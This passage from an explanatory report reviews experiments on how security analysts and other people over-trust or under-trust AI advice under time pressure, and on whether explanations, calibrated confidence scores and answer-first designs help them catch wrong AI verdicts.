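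Microsoft has since renamed the product the Security Alert Triage Agent and, in a preview version, extended it to some alerts about user accounts and cloud systems. Its documentation describes the same division of labor between agent and analyst. The trial tested only emails. An analyst can read a suspicious email and form an opinion in two minutes, but an alert about odd behavior in a cloud server may take much longer to judge, and a benign verdict on it could be harder to disagree with.

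### A study that seems to have had no wrong answers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, ran a study of similar size in July and August 2025. It randomly assigned 148 people with varying security experience to investigate two alerts either by hand with standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft or with an AI investigation product from the company Dropzone AI. One alert concerned access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other concerned failed logins to Microsoft accounts. The alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that the AI-assisted group was 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate.

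The accuracy figures differ between accounts of the study. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports 97% with AI and 68% without it on the storage alert, and 85% and 63% on the login alert. These are gains of 29 and 22 percentage points. The press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) swaps the two gains, with 22 for the storage alert and 29 for the login alert. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) has the same results for the AI group but 86% and 81% for manual work, which would cut the gains to 11 and 4 points. People with AI were more accurate in every account, but it is unclear by how much.

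None of these accounts mentions a case in which the AI was wrong. Dropzone AI says both alerts had already passed a first triage, and Virtualization Review quotes the report's statement that the study covered investigations "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". If the product reached the right conclusion both times, a participant who copied it without thinking would have scored as well as one who checked every log entry. The study would then show that a correct AI helps people, but it could not detect over-trust.

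Bono's trial shows how much such a design can hide. If we count only the 23 emails on which the agent was right, the Aware group was correct 86% of the time and the Control group 68%. That 18-point gain is similar to the alliance's result, but it leaves out that analysts with the agent were almost three times as likely to miss an attack when the agent was wrong.

Virtualization Review nevertheless attributes the improvement to real efficiency rather than overreliance, because the AI group was no more confident than the manual group. Both rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. But people can follow an AI uncritically without feeling unusually sure of themselves. Despite its high confidence, the manual group was wrong about a third of the time by the alliance's own figures, so confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy in this study.

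The alliance also presents the AI as a defense against fatigue. From the first alert to the second, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% in the manual group and by 16% in the AI group. Two alerts are far fewer than a normal shift's worth, and the second may have been harder to document fully. The smaller drop in the AI group is still a point in the product's favor.

Dropzone AI, which calls the study independent, is a corporate member of the alliance and supported the project. The alliance says its own analysts interpreted the data and members have no influence on its research. The lack of a test with planted errors matters more than the sponsorship, since a Microsoft employee did plant errors in a trial of Microsoft's product.

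Some participants might also have under-trusted the AI. On the login alert, 15% of those with AI reached the wrong conclusion. If the AI was right, they overruled it, misread it or missed what it had found. A third alert with a deliberately wrong AI conclusion would have made the results much easier to interpret, and 148 participants would probably have been enough to detect an effect as large as the one Bono found.

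## What time pressure does to people who get AI advice

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how much time pressure adds to mistakes like those in Bono's phishing trial. Researchers would have to give SOC analysts the same alerts and the same wrong AI verdicts, then randomly assign some of them less time. The closest experiment, Malamas and Koutras's simulated queue, did not vary the time available.

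The evidence comes from work outside SOCs, including pathology, airport security and logic puzzles, and it only partly applies to SOCs. Most of these tasks involve a single image or page, while checking an alert can mean opening several logs. The researchers also mostly created time pressure with a countdown on each item, whereas analysts feel it from long alert queues and fast-moving intruders.

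### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half with over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

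The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a cutoff of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for one type of genetic test. A case counted if the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the cutoff, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and the expert's second estimate was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%. Nineteen came from the 280 assessments with a countdown and 19 from the 280 without one, so time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent.

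The errors did appear larger under pressure. In the 19 reversals with a countdown, the experts' estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4 points in the reversals without one. These results are only descriptive, because the researchers had too few cases for the statistical tests they used elsewhere. A rough calculation from their averages and spreads suggests a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in five.

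The 7% figure is a share of all the assessments made with AI, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher among the cases in which an expert could have been misled. But people who repeat a difficult visual estimate after two weeks sometimes change their minds without any advice, so the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved from their original estimate toward the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average was 0.48 without a countdown and 0.54 with one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). If an expert's own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 60%, moving by these averages would give final answers of about 39% and 42%. A shift this small cannot explain errors that were eight points larger, unless the extra reliance was concentrated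 in cases where the AI was wrong.

The AI still helped overall. Experts working alone were off by an average of 13.6 points without a countdown and 15.3 with one. With the AI, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2. On average, hurried experts with this AI were somewhat more accurate than unhurried experts without it.

### Advice before or after a person's own judgment

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer effect of time pressure on reliance. Online participants played doctors to sick aliens, using written rules to choose the best medicine for each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored one point, a second-best medicine half a point and a wrong one nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so always copying it would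 have scored 70% on average.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a session timer and a second timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. Some people saw the AI's advice before answering, while others answered first and could then revise their answers. Another group, not shown in the table, saw a mixture of formats.

| | Average score, no timer → timer | Seconds per alien, no timer → timer | Followed wrong or second-best advice, no timer → timer |
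|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When participants saw the AI's advice before answering, those with a timer worked almost twice as fast and followed poor advice much more often (p = 0.008). Their score hardly fell, partly because most of the advice was good and half of the poor advice still earned half a point. People without AI lost 15 points. Answering before seeing the advice reduced reliance on poor advice, but under time pressure it took about a third longer per alien and raised the average score by only two points.

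An earlier experiment with 159 people had less clear results. Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off for the same participants every five minutes. Reliance on poor advice rose from 51% to 56% with the timer on, but the difference was not statistically significant, probably because people who had worked with the timer kept working fast after it disappeared. If SOC analysts behave the same way, they may keep using shortcuts from busy shifts when work is quiet.

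*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports that the effect of time pressure also depended on when people received advice. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to look for threats in each X-ray image of luggage, working alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before they inspected the image, the shorter limit made their decisions worse, as it did for people working alone. When the advice came after their own inspection, the shorter limit hurt only the people without an aid. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

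### What people stop checking when they hurry

Suppose an analyst opens an alert about an unusual sign-in that an AI has marked benign. With ten minutes, the analyst might check the account's earlier sign-ins, the laptop's recent activity and any related alerts, but an analyst with only one minute has to skip some of these checks.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured how much of each X-ray image people searched before deciding whether the bag held a gun or knife. The 45 participants, all novices, saw each image for a fifth of a second and then searched it through a small window that they moved with the mouse. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. In half of the trials, an automated aid gave its verdict first. The aid was about as reliable as the agent in Bono's trial, with about 78% of its "threat"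 verdicts and 96% of its "no threat" verdicts correct.

The hurried group stopped searching sooner, especially when the bag held no weapon. People given ten seconds uncovered 23 percentage points more of the image on harmless bags than on bags with a weapon, while for people given five seconds the difference was 17 points. The hurried group moved the window about 30% faster, but this did not make up for the lost time. Accuracy fell from 90% to 84%, mostly because they missed more weapons. The experiment treated a bag as harmless if nobody answered in time, much as happens with an alert that no analyst reaches, so some of these misses were perhaps bags they never finished searching.

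Hurrying also narrowed people's attention. In the study, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People did equally well wherever the weapon was when they had ten seconds, but with five, their accuracy was 4.8 points lower when it was outside that quarter. Looking in the usual place first is a good strategy when hurried, but a smuggler or hacker who knows about it can exploit it. With less time, interns like those in Kersten and colleagues' study might first stop checking the related alerts, which they often skipped anyway, though nobody has tested this.

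As people gather less evidence of their own, they can give more weight to the AI's verdict, because reading it takes almost no effort. But once people have an answer of their own, keeping it takes the least effort. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation. Those with less time to reconsider usually relied on the AI less.

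Time pressure could therefore make analysts over-trust or under-trust the same tool, depending on when its verdict appears. A triage agent usually gives its verdict before an analyst opens the alert, which makes over-trust more likely. An analyst who has already dismissed an alert as routine may ignore a verdict of malicious that arrives a minute later.

Time pressure does not always make people rely more on an aid. In Rieger and colleagues' luggage experiment, people searched harmless bags less when they had the aid, but the five-second limit did not strengthen this effect. The researchers suggest that earlier experiments used much tighter limits. They also note that their participants had little reason to rely on the aid, since they were slightly more accurate without it (88.3% against 86.3%).

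These experiments all used simple aids that give one recommendation at a time. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied 40 freelance developers who had either one hour or four to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. They recorded each developer's screen and used a language model to estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. By this estimate, AI saved 45% of the steps in the one-hour group and 31% in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The one-hour group also pasted in more of the AI's output directly and went back and forth with it less.

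Analysts might plausibly use a chat assistant this way during an attack, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Padmakumar and colleagues treated it as established that time pressure increases reliance, and ran the experiment to check whether their new measure would detect this. Two other measures, the share of AI-written code that developers kept and their own ratings of mental effort, showed no significant difference. The study did not test whether the developers accepted more wrong output.

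### Bias or sensible economy

Checking less may be reasonable. An analyst with time to examine only 50 of 500 alerts has to accept the tool's verdict on most of the others or leave them unjudged. The disagreement is over whether people who follow advice more under pressure are using their time well.

On one view, this behavior is a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey for the idea that people come to regard automated suggestions as infallible and stop looking for evidence themselves. Salatino et al. cite the same review for the claim that time pressure may lead to this overreliance. If this is right, a hurried analyst stops checking the alerts the tool handles poorly as well as those it handles well.

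People may instead skip checks because their time is worth more elsewhere. In the simulated drone task in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people with less time to search for targets depended more on an automated aid, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow its advice and did at least as well as the aid alone. Time pressure seems to have corrected under-trust here.

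In the alien puzzles, working faster under time pressure also looks sensible if the goal is to treat as many patients as possible. At the average speeds and scores in the table, a person who saw the advice first would earn about 12 points in 20 minutes without a timer and about 22 with one. But the points lost to imperfect answers would also double, from about four to about eight. Whether the extra speed is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. A SOC that closes twice as many alerts in an hour may be no better off if it also misses twice as many attacks.

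Both views predict that people will accept more of the AI's verdicts when they have less time, so counting how often they accept them cannot settle the question. Seeing which verdicts they still check would be more informative. In the earlier example, the AI marked 935 alerts as benign. Three missed attacks were among the 100 unfamiliar sign-ins, and one was among the other 835 alerts. Suppose analysts know this and have time for only 50 checks.

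| How analysts use 50 checks | Verdicts accepted unchecked | Missed attacks found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All on unfamiliar sign-ins | 885 | 1.5 |
| Spread evenly over all benign verdicts | 885 | 0.2 |

An experiment could give analysts such a queue with plenty of time and then with little. If they economize sensibly, they will stop checking the reliable verdicts first and keep checking the sign-ins. If they are biased in the way the first view suggests, they will cut back on checking the sign-ins too. Raising the penalty for a missed attack should also make analysts who economize sensibly check more.

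The experimenters would have to tell the analysts how often the tool is wrong on each type of alert, or at least ask them how often they think it is. *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) reports that people using a decision aid largely followed the rules of rational decision-making, but relied on their own estimate of the aid's accuracy, which could differ from its real accuracy. An analyst who wrongly believes that a tool is excellent on sign-ins would look biased in this test while reasoning sensibly. Better information about the tool could help that analyst, but would do little for one who knows the error rates and still stops checking.

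None of the experiments described here seems to have made this comparison, though some of their results are relevant. Among participants who saw a mixture of formats, Swaroop and colleagues separately analyzed those who followed poor advice most often. On hard puzzles with a timer, these people scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. Copying the AI on every puzzle would have scored about 70% on average and taken very little time, so their 55% is hard to explain as a sensible way to save time. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group.

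Explaining advice to people may not help them much if they have no time to read the explanation. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. A more transparent display improved their decisions in general but did not offset the effect of the shorter time limit.

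### Who is more likely to follow wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Most then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

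When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper's unadjusted figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The experiment did not compare people with and without a time limit, so it cannot show whether cadets cope better with pressure.

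Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training made the difference. This is possible, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own first answer to the AI's. Adjusting statistically for practice scores reduces this problem, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public survey also dates from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, by which time many more people had used AI.

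The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues count "algorithm aversion" in 44% of rounds for cadets and 45% for the public. Judging by the number of rounds, however, these figures include people whose first answer already matched the AI's correct advice and who kept it, so they are a poor measure of how many people distrusted the AI.

Experience seems to reduce reliance among professionals too. In the pathology study, each step up in experience (for example, from under five years to five to ten) was associated with a 0.06 drop on the scale of movement toward the AI's estimate. The countdown had an average effect of the same size in the opposite direction. The drop with experience applied to advice in general, so experienced pathologists may also have gained less from the AI when it was right.

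In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found a similar pattern across experiments. They counted nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not, and all four of those tested experts on tasks from their own field. Among the nine that found bias, the evidence was much weaker when experts did their usual kind of work. Five of the other studies that found bias used workers from Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, often to judge subjects they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies differed in many other ways, and the review's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact counts.

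Ziadeh and Knoche point out that online workers try to finish tasks quickly because that is how they earn money. What looks like a lack of expertise in these studies may therefore partly be haste or indifference to the result. Expertise alone seems to offer limited protection. In Bono's trial, wrong benign verdicts misled many of the professional analysts, although their pay also rewarded speed.

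People with the same level of expertise also differ in how readily they follow advice. In the alien puzzles, where nobody had any expertise, the people who followed poor advice most in the first ten minutes tended to do the same in the next ten. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict which people did this. To find out which analysts follow wrong verdicts under pressure, a SOC would probably have to plant some wrong verdicts and see who follows them.

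## Whether explanations and confidence scores help analysts judge AI advice

An analyst who sees only the AI's verdict, such as "benign", can accept it, reject it or repeat the investigation. An explanation also lets the analyst check the AI's reasons. Ndichu and colleagues warn that opaque decisions can lead to both over-trust and under-trust. A confidence score gives the analyst less to check, but it could help a hurried analyst decide which verdicts to doubt.

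### What analysts say they want

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in SOCs and interviewed 24 analysts (nine tier-1, eleven tier-2 and four tier-3) for *Too Much to Trust*. The paper gives almost no percentages from the survey, so its findings rest mostly on the interviews.

The interviewees wanted a short summary, the evidence that triggered the alert (such as a known malicious domain) and a recommended next step. They also wanted context, such as the user's role, the machine's importance and the outcome of similar alerts. Few mentioned using charts that showed how much each feature had contributed to the model's score. Tier-1 analysts preferred a few lines of text, tier-2 analysts preferred an account linking related alerts, and tier-3 analysts preferred details of the model and its uncertainty.

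For an alert about a failed login by a user called "admin", a standard explanation technique would highlight the words "invalid user" and "admin" in the log, which the analyst can already see. Rastogi and colleagues would instead have the tool report three things the analyst can look up: the same address has tried several machines, this machine has no "admin" account, and the attempts match a known password-guessing campaign.

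Participants were also willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One reasoned that information that was 60% accurate would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which ones. Participants hesitated to trust a score without context, and some said they might ignore a long or obscure justification and investigate for themselves. These attitudes could lead analysts to over-trust an inaccurate tool with good explanations and under-trust an accurate one with poor explanations.

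The interviews recorded which explanations participants said they preferred, but did not test whether those explanations helped anyone judge alerts correctly. Rastogi and colleagues propose that trust rises with the amount of explanation and then falls when there is too much. In their published scores, which they derived from interview statements, average trust rises from 4.8 out of 10 for low detail to 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The scores show no fall, although the published table leaves out some of the data.

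The paper also reports a small performance test of its own design, which adapts explanations to the analyst's tier. Average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert, and participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% for basic explanations. The paper doesn't report the number of participants. Matching the model's confidence is useful only if that confidence is accurate.

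### Four styles of explanation

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured performance more directly. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation. One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar, and another gave a written rationale of two or three sentences. A third, the counterfactual, stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a threat list. The fourth, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar that the user could expand into a rationale.

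| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions reversed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Hybrid and counterfactual explanations both led to significantly more correct decisions than the other two styles, but did not differ significantly from each other. Counterfactuals took the most effort. Each percentage comes from 96 decisions (24 people judging four alerts per style), so the exact figures are uncertain. Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the study cannot show whether explanations are better than none.

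The score that Rajhans labels "trust calibration" comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system. A score of 78 could be too high or too low, depending on how often the AI was right, which the paper does not report. The paper also calls the hybrid's reversals "justified", although it counted every change of mind, whether or not the new answer was correct.

Suppose the AI was right on 90% of the alerts and participants alone would have been right on 60%. A style that simply persuaded people to copy the AI would raise accuracy, trust and reversals without helping anyone catch an AI error. The results are equally consistent with such copying and with participants matching their trust more closely to the AI's reliability. Accuracy on the alerts where the AI was wrong would distinguish the two. Rajhans observes that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically,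 but gives no figures.

### What a confidence score should mean

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. If a tool's scores are calibrated, 80% of the alerts it scores at 0.8 should be real attacks. A team can test this by grouping past alerts by score and counting the attacks in each group. If only 40 of 100 alerts scored at 0.8 were attacks, the tool is overconfident, and the team can treat that score as 0.4.

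The analyst still has to decide how high the probability must be to justify escalating. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Closing the alert is a mistake only if it is real, so closing costs *pM* on average. Escalating is a mistake only if the alert is harmless, so it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Escalating is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to

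*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Among 100 alerts with exactly a 5% chance of being real, escalating them all would cause 95 false alarms. Closing them all would miss five attacks, which cost as much as 95 false alarms. (The earlier thresholds for Organization A simply divided a step's cost by the loss it would prevent, because the team pays for the step even when the attack is real. With a ratio of 19, that rule gives 5.3%, almost the same answer.)

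Under this threshold, analysts should escalate some alerts that the tool calls benign. If a tool is 90% confident that an alert is benign, and the score is calibrated, the alert has a 10% chance of being an attack, so the analyst should escalate it. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, malicious verdicts were right 24.6% of the time, nearly five times the threshold, so analysts should escalate those alerts too. Benign verdicts on unfamiliar sign-ins were wrong 3% of the time, so those alerts would be worth escalating only if a miss cost more than about 32 times as much as a false alarm.

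Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A tool that scored every alert in that example at 2% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Calibration can also fail when a tool moves to a new network. Suppose a vendor calibrates it on test data in which half the alerts are attacks. Attacks are then four times as likely as harmless alerts to get a score of 0.8. In a SOC where only 2% of alerts are attacks, the odds that an alert with this score is an attack are 4 × 2/98, a probability of about 7.5%. That is still above the 5% threshold, but an analyst who expected four out of five such alerts to be real would soon stop believing the tool.

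In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied the threshold formula to a public network traffic dataset. They treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%. They then tested three escalation rules on two standard detection models.

| Escalate when | Logistic regression: misses / false alarms | Random forest: misses / false alarms |
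|---|---|---|
| Raw score is at least 0.5 | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| Raw score is at least 0.7 | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated score is at least 0.091 | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

When each miss counted as ten false alarms, the 0.091 threshold cut the weighted error total by 83% for the first model and 93% for the second, compared with the 0.5 threshold. No analysts took part, so a 0.7 threshold stood in for people who over-trust raw scores, and the 0.091 threshold for people who follow a well-designed display. The simulation confirms that a low threshold reduces the weighted total when misses count for much more than false alarms, which the formula already implies. It can't show that real analysts would escalate an alert labeled 10%. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a 40-person study as future work.

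The design also has a flaw that would matter with real users. It labels alerts between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain and escalates them as a precaution, but they would be escalated anyway because they exceed the 9.1% threshold. It labels an alert at 9% "low uncertainty", even though the choice between closing and escalating is closest there. A display should put its warning near the threshold rather than near 50%.

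### Reasons that persuade even when they are wrong

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers in which information about a model's uncertainty improved people's decisions. Their new experiment, on written explanations, had less encouraging results. They asked 320 people to predict someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

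The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance with explanations was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style mainly slowed people down. Assertive wording is itself a risk, but a vendor can't eliminate over-reliance just by making the explanations sound neutral.

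In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations separately from sources (links that people could open to check an answer). The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
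|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, though they helped less than explanations when the AI was right. People given only explanations judged answers correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than people given only sources when the AI was right, and 14.6 points less often when it was wrong. If all mistakes are equally harmful, explanations are better than sources once the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as with benign verdicts in the earlier example, that threshold rises to about 98%. These percentages come from quiz questions chosen to be hard, so only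 the direction of the effects is likely to hold in a SOC.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened any of the sources they had. When people opened a source, they took about twice as long (2.1 minutes against 1.1) and were right more often when the AI was wrong (37% against 24%). The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. In a SOC, the equivalent is a link to the log entry behind a claim, and analysts with a long queue may not open that either.

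Contradictions in a written explanation can also help people notice that an answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that when an answer was wrong, people were right 30% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself and 17% of the time if the explanation was consistent. Fluent, consistent reasons for a wrong verdict are therefore more dangerous than contradictory ones. Bono's phishing trial used reasons of this kind, but no group saw verdicts without them, so the trial cannot separate attacks missed because of the reasons from those missed because of the verdict itself.

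*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports somewhat better results for explanations. In two comparisons, explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But the paper found no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

### When checking is easier than solving

People may ignore explanations because checking them is about as much work as doing the task alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the correct exit with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

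On easy and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not measurably reduce how often people accepted wrong answers. On the hardest mazes it did, because following a colored line was much easier than finding the way out. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. When the route changed color after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

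The last result suggests that over-trust is partly a choice about effort, as the defenders of hurried analysts argue. It also suggests judging explanations in a SOC by whether an analyst can check the AI's reason faster than they could repeat the investigation. Suppose an AI clears an unfamiliar sign-in because the employee is traveling. An analyst can check a link to the approved travel request in a few seconds, but checking the statement "The activity is consistent with the user's normal behavior" may take ten minutes in the logs.

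The mazes were a favorable case, though, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. If a triage agent overlooks a log entry, the entries it does cite may all pass the analyst's check, which might make the analyst more confident in a wrong verdict. To make such an omission easier to notice, an explanation would need to show which evidence the agent looked for and did not find, or which logs it never opened.

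Another approach is to give evidence without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that chooses relevant information about an alert and shows evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people who were not SOC analysts were 21.1% more accurate and 24% faster with it. They had no verdict to copy, but people could still over-trust the assistant's choice of what to show. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

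### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If people don't check explanations by choice, a tool can make them think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 online workers, who had to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals. In one design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

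| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation shown at once | The three designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs reduced over-trust but did not eliminate it, and they did not improve overall accuracy. People caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its good advice. These averages suggest that accuracy on the questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the results give no evidence that answering first works better than a delay or a button.

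With the three designs, over-trust fell significantly among participants who said they enjoy demanding mental work, but the drop among the others was smaller and not significant. Participants found the designs more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion immediately, so analysts might look for ways around them.

Answering first can also lead to under-trust. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and then its explanation. The reported statistics imply about 27 participants. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, even though they had heard that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their confidence rose over the three stages. Everyone answered first, so it is unclear whether doing so made them cling to their own answers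 or they would have resisted the AI regardless.

Buçinca and colleagues do not report how long each design took. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to every 100 alerts. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, people under time pressure took about a third longer when they answered before seeing the advice than when they saw it first. The increase could be much larger in a SOC, because making a genuine first judgment takes about as long as working without the AI.

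It makes more sense to require analysts to answer first only where the AI is weak. If the effects in the meal experiment carried over to benign verdicts, analysts would become 19 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about five points less accurate when it was right. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, requiring a first answer is worthwhile when more than about 1.4% of the verdicts are wrong, not counting the analysts' time. By that standard, it would be worthwhile for the unfamiliar sign-ins in the earlier example, but not for the other benign verdicts.

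Recording those first answers would also help a team measure over-trust and under-trust. Once the team knew which alerts were real, it could count how often analysts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (over-trust) and how often they kept a wrong answer after seeing the AI's right one (under-trust).

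## AI assistants in working security teams

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts judged only 25 emails. Analysts at work may use the same AI assistant for months, choose which alerts to give it, and be accountable for the tickets they close. Their trust can change over that time, but nobody controls when the AI is wrong, so it is harder to tell whether a change in trust was justified.

### An assistant built inside a university SOC

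Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an assistant that researchers built while working in a large university's SOC. Two doctoral students joined the team as tier-1 analysts during a 14-month study and found that most of the time on a ticket (the record of an alert and its outcome) went into copying addresses and names between systems. So they built a language-model agent, the Companion, to do the copying. It looks up outside addresses in threat databases, searches the logs for the machine involved, identifies the owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can read the SOC's systems but cannot change them, and a person closes every ticket.

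The two researchers used the Companion themselves until they were comfortable relying on it. In late April 2026 they offered it to colleagues the managers considered experienced, because novices were more likely to miss its mistakes. By the end of July, six of the ten analysts then in the SOC had used it, on a total of 108 tickets. Three people handled 100 of those tickets. Use was voluntary, so analysts may have picked tickets they expected the Companion to handle well.

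Analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion in the first four weeks. Its early drafts gave the results of each lookup as text, and analysts would not accept them. One insisted on repeating the lookups by hand, which defeated the purpose of automating them. The researchers then made the Companion attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. The language model could not produce images, so a screenshot was good evidence that a result was real. Analysts ran 105 more tickets through the Companion in the next nine weeks. In the last four weeks tracked, it handled 48% of the SOC's tickets.

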